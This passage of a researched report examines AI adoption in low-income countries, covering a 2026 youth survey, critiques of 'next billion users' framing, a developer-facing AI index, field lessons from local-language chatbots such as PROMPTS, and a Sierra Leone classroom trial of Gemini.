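The 2026 youth AI survey covers more of the Global South. The charity Restless Development ran it in March with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. Three of the university researchers report in Stuff (2026), a South African technology magazine, that nearly 80% of the 1,864 participants, aged 18 to 35, expected AI to improve their education. Two thirds used AI every day. Half expected it to improve their work and economic prospects within five years, though only 14% already earned money directly from AI tools.

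These young people were hopeful, but the more often they used AI, the more they worried about it. Daily users worried most about who owned their data and how much power AI companies had. A Ugandan woman said that AI "barely knows the spellings, grammar" of Luganda, the most widely spoken indigenous language in her country. Participants overwhelmingly wanted governments, not technology companies, to make the rules.

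This is evidence against any general claim that people in poorer countries trust AI without question. It doesn't overturn the loan study, because some mistakes are much easier to see than others. A Luganda speaker can recognise bad Luganda at once, but a loan applicant who doesn't know the lender's formula can't easily tell whether a refusal was wrong.

The researchers describe the survey as covering ten countries in Africa and South Asia, with Britain for comparison. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,864 responses from more than 65 countries, with the most from those eleven. The figure of nearly 80% therefore includes people outside the ten countries. The researchers say more than seven in ten participants from lower-income countries expected better education and learning.

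The sample also leaves out everyone over 35, and probably most of the people who are hardest to reach. Most people in low-income countries are offline, so a group in which two thirds use AI daily is unlikely to resemble the young people of Uganda or Sierra Leone as a whole. Some participants had only basic phones, and in every African country surveyed except Nigeria, more than half said high data costs limited their access. But people who can't afford any data were presumably less likely to take part.

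Even within the sample, 38% of men said they knew a lot about AI, compared with 23% of women, and men were almost twice as likely to have used it to look for work. The survey may also have missed people who use a chatbot only through a relative, since they might well answer that they don't use AI.

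## How well do the term and the approach hold up today?

The industry's definition of "next billion users" includes both a woman in Bangalore who asks a neighbour to dial for her and a Ugandan student who recently came online and now uses a chatbot every day. These two people need different things from a designer. Critics object that such terms group them together and describe people as future customers.

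### The objections to the term

The debate about selling to the poor began before AI was part of it. The business scholar C. K. Prahalad argued in 2006 that companies could reduce poverty by serving poor customers at a profit. As Rawat and colleagues recount, Aneel Karnani replied that poor people need attention as workers and producers, not only as buyers of cheap products.

People make the same complaint about the term "Global South". For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners in AI ethics about the term and identified four criticisms in their answers.

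The first is that it hides differences in power. A South African researcher pointed out that China builds internet cables in Africa and largely sets the terms, yet both appear "under the banner of Global South". A Black Brazilian interviewee said that Black Brazilians often have more in common with lower-caste Indians than with the white elite of São Paulo.

Many people also use the term to mean "backward". An Ethiopian interviewee who sat on an international panel kept getting questions about AI regulation in Africa, as if its more than 50 countries had one policy. A related stereotype is that people in these parts of the world don't understand technology. One Brazilian recalled that after facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, the media blamed the local police for misusing it and did not question the technology.

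The last criticism is that companies see these countries as places to sell things. An Indian researcher said that engineers add features such as cash payment for Uber but "never invent a plug-in when it's not about selling". An interviewee at a large technology company said that training people to use AI creates "a long-term relationship with a future customer".

Despite all this, 18 of the 20 had used "Global South" in their own online writing, and only two had used it in an openly critical way. Several said they had little choice. A Latin American researcher has to explain why a study of her own country matters to anyone else, while American researchers seldom mention that their work is about America. The familiar term helps her get published. Others use it because it draws attention to a shared history of colonialism. A few preferred "Majority World", but that term lumps countries together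 just as much. Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming particular countries and communities instead.

Their interviewees all spoke English and mostly worked in universities or charities, so the study doesn't show what new internet users think of either term. The study also wasn't about "next billion users", but the complaints about lumping and selling apply to that phrase at least as well. Figures on AI use support the complaint about lumping. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), middle-income countries produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, while low-income countries produced less than 1%.

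Sambasivan's best defense is that she used the phrase to describe a situation rather than a region. People who are new to the internet, buy data in small amounts and share a phone can have similar problems in Lagos and Lucknow, and a designer who knows this can help people in both cities. Her papers also usually describe particular groups, such as sex workers at one shelter in Bangalore, and she warned against assuming that all poor people share phones. Her main study of fairness names India in its title. The commercial phrase probably also helped her persuade a company to pay for research on people it might otherwise have ignored.

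This reply is a better defense of her research than of the term. Someone who came online in 2017 is no longer new but may still share a phone with three relatives. "People who share a phone" is a longer description, but designers can act on it, and it stays accurate as users gain experience.

### Arora on play and hope

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, used the phrase as the title of her book *The Next Billion Users* (2019), which attacks a different stereotype. Through fieldwork in several countries, she found that poor people mostly want the same things online as everyone else, including games, films, friendship and romance, though aid agencies and companies often imagine them studying, looking for work or checking crop prices. She had once worked on a project that brought computers to a rural town in southern India. The organisers pictured farmers looking up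 prices and women looking up health advice, but villagers largely used the computers for entertainment.

In *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), Arora contrasts Western gloom about technology with the optimism of many young people elsewhere. She thinks their hope is reasonable because new technology may offer them chances that older institutions never did. She also thinks designers should learn from that hope.

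Arora and Sambasivan agree on a good deal. Both reject the idea that poor people are passive recipients of help, and both found that sharing a device was ordinary. Arora describes teenagers in the Himalayas who grew closer by sharing one computer, along with passwords and profiles. Sambasivan's 2017 framework also allowed for enjoyment, with dimensions for local taste and small surprises.

Arora and Sambasivan differ mainly in emphasis. In Arora's example, sharing brings friends together, while many of the women Sambasivan interviewed had to hide things from the relatives who shared their phones. Arora sees optimism as something to build on, whereas Sambasivan and her colleagues showed how trust left borrowers exposed to harsh lenders. Both can be right about the same person, since a borrower may have good reason to prefer an app to the moneylender and still be wrong to blame herself when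 the app denies her a loan.

Arora's warning about planners' assumptions also applies to AI. The Center for Global Development describes teachers in Sierra Leone who asked for lesson plans, but also for help with insurance claims and awkward situations with students and supervisors. AI companies usually sort requests into categories based on office work, so their statistics may miss much of what poorer people find useful.

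### Which constraints have eased

Sambasivan's early advice assumed weak networks, expensive data and cheap phones. Networks have improved the most. The ITU estimates that about 200 million more people are online in 2026 than in 2025. But networks faster than 3G are much less evenly spread. *ITU: About 6.3 Billion Internet Users Worldwide in 2026* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, cites ITU figures showing that 5G reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

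Phone ownership is still a problem in low-income countries, where only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, compared with 84% worldwide. Just 32% of people in these countries use the internet, so many phone owners must be offline. The gap in internet use between urban and rural areas (82% against 63%) is much wider than the gap between men and women (79% against 74%).

The price of AI has fallen faster than the cost of access to it. Even a free chatbot requires data and a phone that can run it, and the cost of data held back many participants in the 2026 youth survey. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, likewise blame high costs and a lack of digital skills for leaving billions of people behind.

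Designers could reduce some of these burdens. An app could tell users how much data a question will need, save questions until the phone has a connection, or run a small model on the phone itself. *Alignment Debt* (2025) calls such features technically achievable but warns that companies have no market incentive to build them for African users, because the companies' most profitable customers have cheap data and steady connections. This complicates the objection that companies see the next billion users as a market, since some of these people may suffer more because companies don't find them profitable enough.

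Speech software can help people who can't read, but only if it understands their language. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that models could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but developers had no software that could recognise it in speech. Kikuyu speakers who could read and type could therefore use a chatbot, but those who couldn't read needed someone to help them. Most models didn't support Oromo, which is spoken in Ethiopia, at all. The study's interviews date from mid-2025, and support for some languages may have improved since.

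Sharing a phone still makes privacy difficult, and better networks don't change that. Chatbots may make the problem worse, because many save past conversations. A woman who once had to delete a few searches before handing over her phone may now have to delete pages of questions about her health or marriage.

### What happened to Google's programme

Google closed two of its best-known products for new users partly because conditions had improved. In 2020 it began to wind down Google Station, which offered free Wi-Fi at hundreds of Indian railway stations, explaining that mobile data had become much cheaper. In 2022 it closed YouTube Go, one of the apps that Sambasivan and her colleagues said their framework had shaped, because the main YouTube app had become better at running on cheap phones and slow networks.

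If the main app did absorb those improvements, closing YouTube Go was partly a success, since people with cheap phones no longer needed a separate product. But YouTube Go also let people choose how much data to use on a video and send videos to a friend's phone offline. A faster main app doesn't fully replace those features for someone like Faith in Thika, who rationed her data.

Arora says Google's 2023 layoffs also hit the Next Billion Users programme. Google announced about 12,000 job cuts across the company that January, but that total doesn't show how many people the programme lost. Google's work in poorer countries has continued in other teams, including the group behind the Sierra Leone trial described below. If Arora is right, though, the company lost some of the people whose main job was to ask what new users needed.

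### The Next-Billion AI Index

The Next-Billion AI Index is something of a successor to the framework. Rawat and colleagues designed it for people choosing an AI system to build on. A system is scored as weak, moderate or strong on each of ten dimensions, which are grouped under three themes.

| Theme | Dimension | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Cost | A clear low-cost way to use it, such as a free tier or local prices |
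| Efficiency | Resources | Runs on basic phones and works offline |
| Practicality | Adaptability | Developers can retrain it and add tools |
| Practicality | Interoperability | Works with other software and lets data in and out easily |
| Practicality | Resilience | Copes with power cuts, long disconnections and noisy input |
| Practicality | Usability | Needs little or no programming to set up |
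| Practicality | Education | Offers tutorials and help in local languages |
| Integrity | Trustworthiness | Publishes tests for safety and bias across different places |
| Integrity | Pluralism | Covers many languages and dialects, with local review and a design for people who read little |
| Integrity | Openness | Open model or strong open standards, with an active community |

The dimensions overlap heavily with the concerns of 2017, especially on cost, offline use and language. The new ones mostly concern developers, who now build on models that other companies control and need to know whether they can inspect or change them. However, none of the ten covers phone sharing, so a system could get top scores on all of them without working safely for several people who use the same phone.

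Rawat and colleagues tried the index in one-hour interviews with 11 founders, developers and other technical staff, most of them in India and the rest mainly in Kenya and Ghana. Ten of the 11 named cost as one of the most important considerations in their work, while five named usability and four named trustworthiness. One said the scores could help rule out unsuitable products. Others found the dimensions too broad, since "cost" might mean the price of setting a system up or the risk of a price rise two years later. Five people thought "robustness" meant giving accurate answers, so the researchers renamed that dimension.

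The participants also scored three types of AI system, but the researchers left the scores out of the paper because they were testing the index, not the systems. Nobody can yet use the scores to choose a model or to check whether high-scoring systems serve people better. Rawat and colleagues did not interview ordinary users.

They also advise against reducing the scores to a single ranking. A cheap, open model that works only in English might score well on most dimensions and still be useless to a farmer who speaks Oromo.

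### What developers learned in the field

Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied eight systems already in use. They interviewed ten AI developers and seven specialists in farming, health, education and law, whose projects covered seven countries and 18 languages. They identified six factors that shaped the systems: language, institutions, safety, the task, the users' circumstances and specialist knowledge.

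Many of the problems appeared only once people used the systems. One team recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones to train software that assesses reading. The software did badly in noisy surroundings, so the team had to collect new recordings and eventually gathered about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children. A farming chatbot recognized "mushroom" as "masoor", a red lentil. A veterinary chatbot gave farmers treatments for goats when they asked about lambs, because the Tamil words are similar.

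Some fixes were simple. To help farmers who speak Bhojpuri, developers listed Bhojpuri words and converted them into Hindi, which the models handled better. Other fixes required users to adapt. When the veterinary team could no longer keep up with local words for illnesses such as fever, it asked farmers to use standard Tamil.

The largest service, PROMPTS, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria by text message, so women with basic phones can use it without paying for data. It has about 350,000 users and receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. A small program first checks each message for danger. The AI handles about 80% of messages, and help desk staff take the medical and urgent ones. For a time, staff also checked the AI's answers in Hausa, in which it was less reliable.

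The help desk works because PROMPTS employs people to staff it. A chatbot for Indian health workers passed hard questions to local experts who already had other jobs, and their replies often came too late. Some health workers left the patient without an answer. In another project, teachers had to review about 800 AI-written lesson plans for each school year in every state, and do it again whenever the curriculum changed.

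These cases support Sambasivan's argument that designers need local knowledge, and they show that a team has to keep paying for it. Some local work also becomes outdated quickly. PROMPTS trained its own Swahili model, which commercial models later overtook. But one of its developers said that waiting a year for better models would have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers.

The most worrying finding is that the teams checked for wrong and dangerous answers but lacked the time and money to look for subtler harms such as caste bias. Sambasivan had called for attention to this kind of harm in her 2021 study. A system can work in users' own language and on their phones and still treat lower-caste users worse.

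The study is better evidence about how teams solve problems than about whether users benefit. The researchers didn't speak to any users and chose only systems that were already running, so they didn't see projects that failed early. Two of the four authors had helped develop three of the systems, though they took no part in the interviews.

### The Sierra Leone trial

A trial in Sierra Leone did measure benefits. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers planned the Gemini lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer while the AI mostly asked guiding questions.

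Maths scores in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Google helped run this trial of its own product, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

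Stronger students gained the most. The researchers estimate that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. The benefit also appeared only in grade 8, the older year group, where it was about 0.35. Grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Announcing the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged the gap between stronger and weaker students and said tools should give the most help to those who need it most.

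Ghahramani also noted that 69% of students reached the target of 12 hours, compared with the 5% typical of voluntary educational technology. That comparison is biased in Gemini's favour, because these students used it in timetabled lessons.

Much of the trial fitted local conditions. The plan allowed for shared devices, and teachers learned to mention Sierra Leone and the students' level in their instructions to the AI. One teacher was pleased that Gemini explained the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language. At each school, a local staff member charged the devices and fixed technical faults. Even so, teachers complained most consistently about internet and power failures. One teacher said that students who struggled with reading called for help "from all angles".

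The trial can't show how much this local adaptation mattered, because the researchers compared Gemini lessons with ordinary ones. To find out, they would need a third group of classes using Gemini without the adaptation. They would also need to test Gemini without a technician on site, since few schools could afford to keep one after a trial ends.
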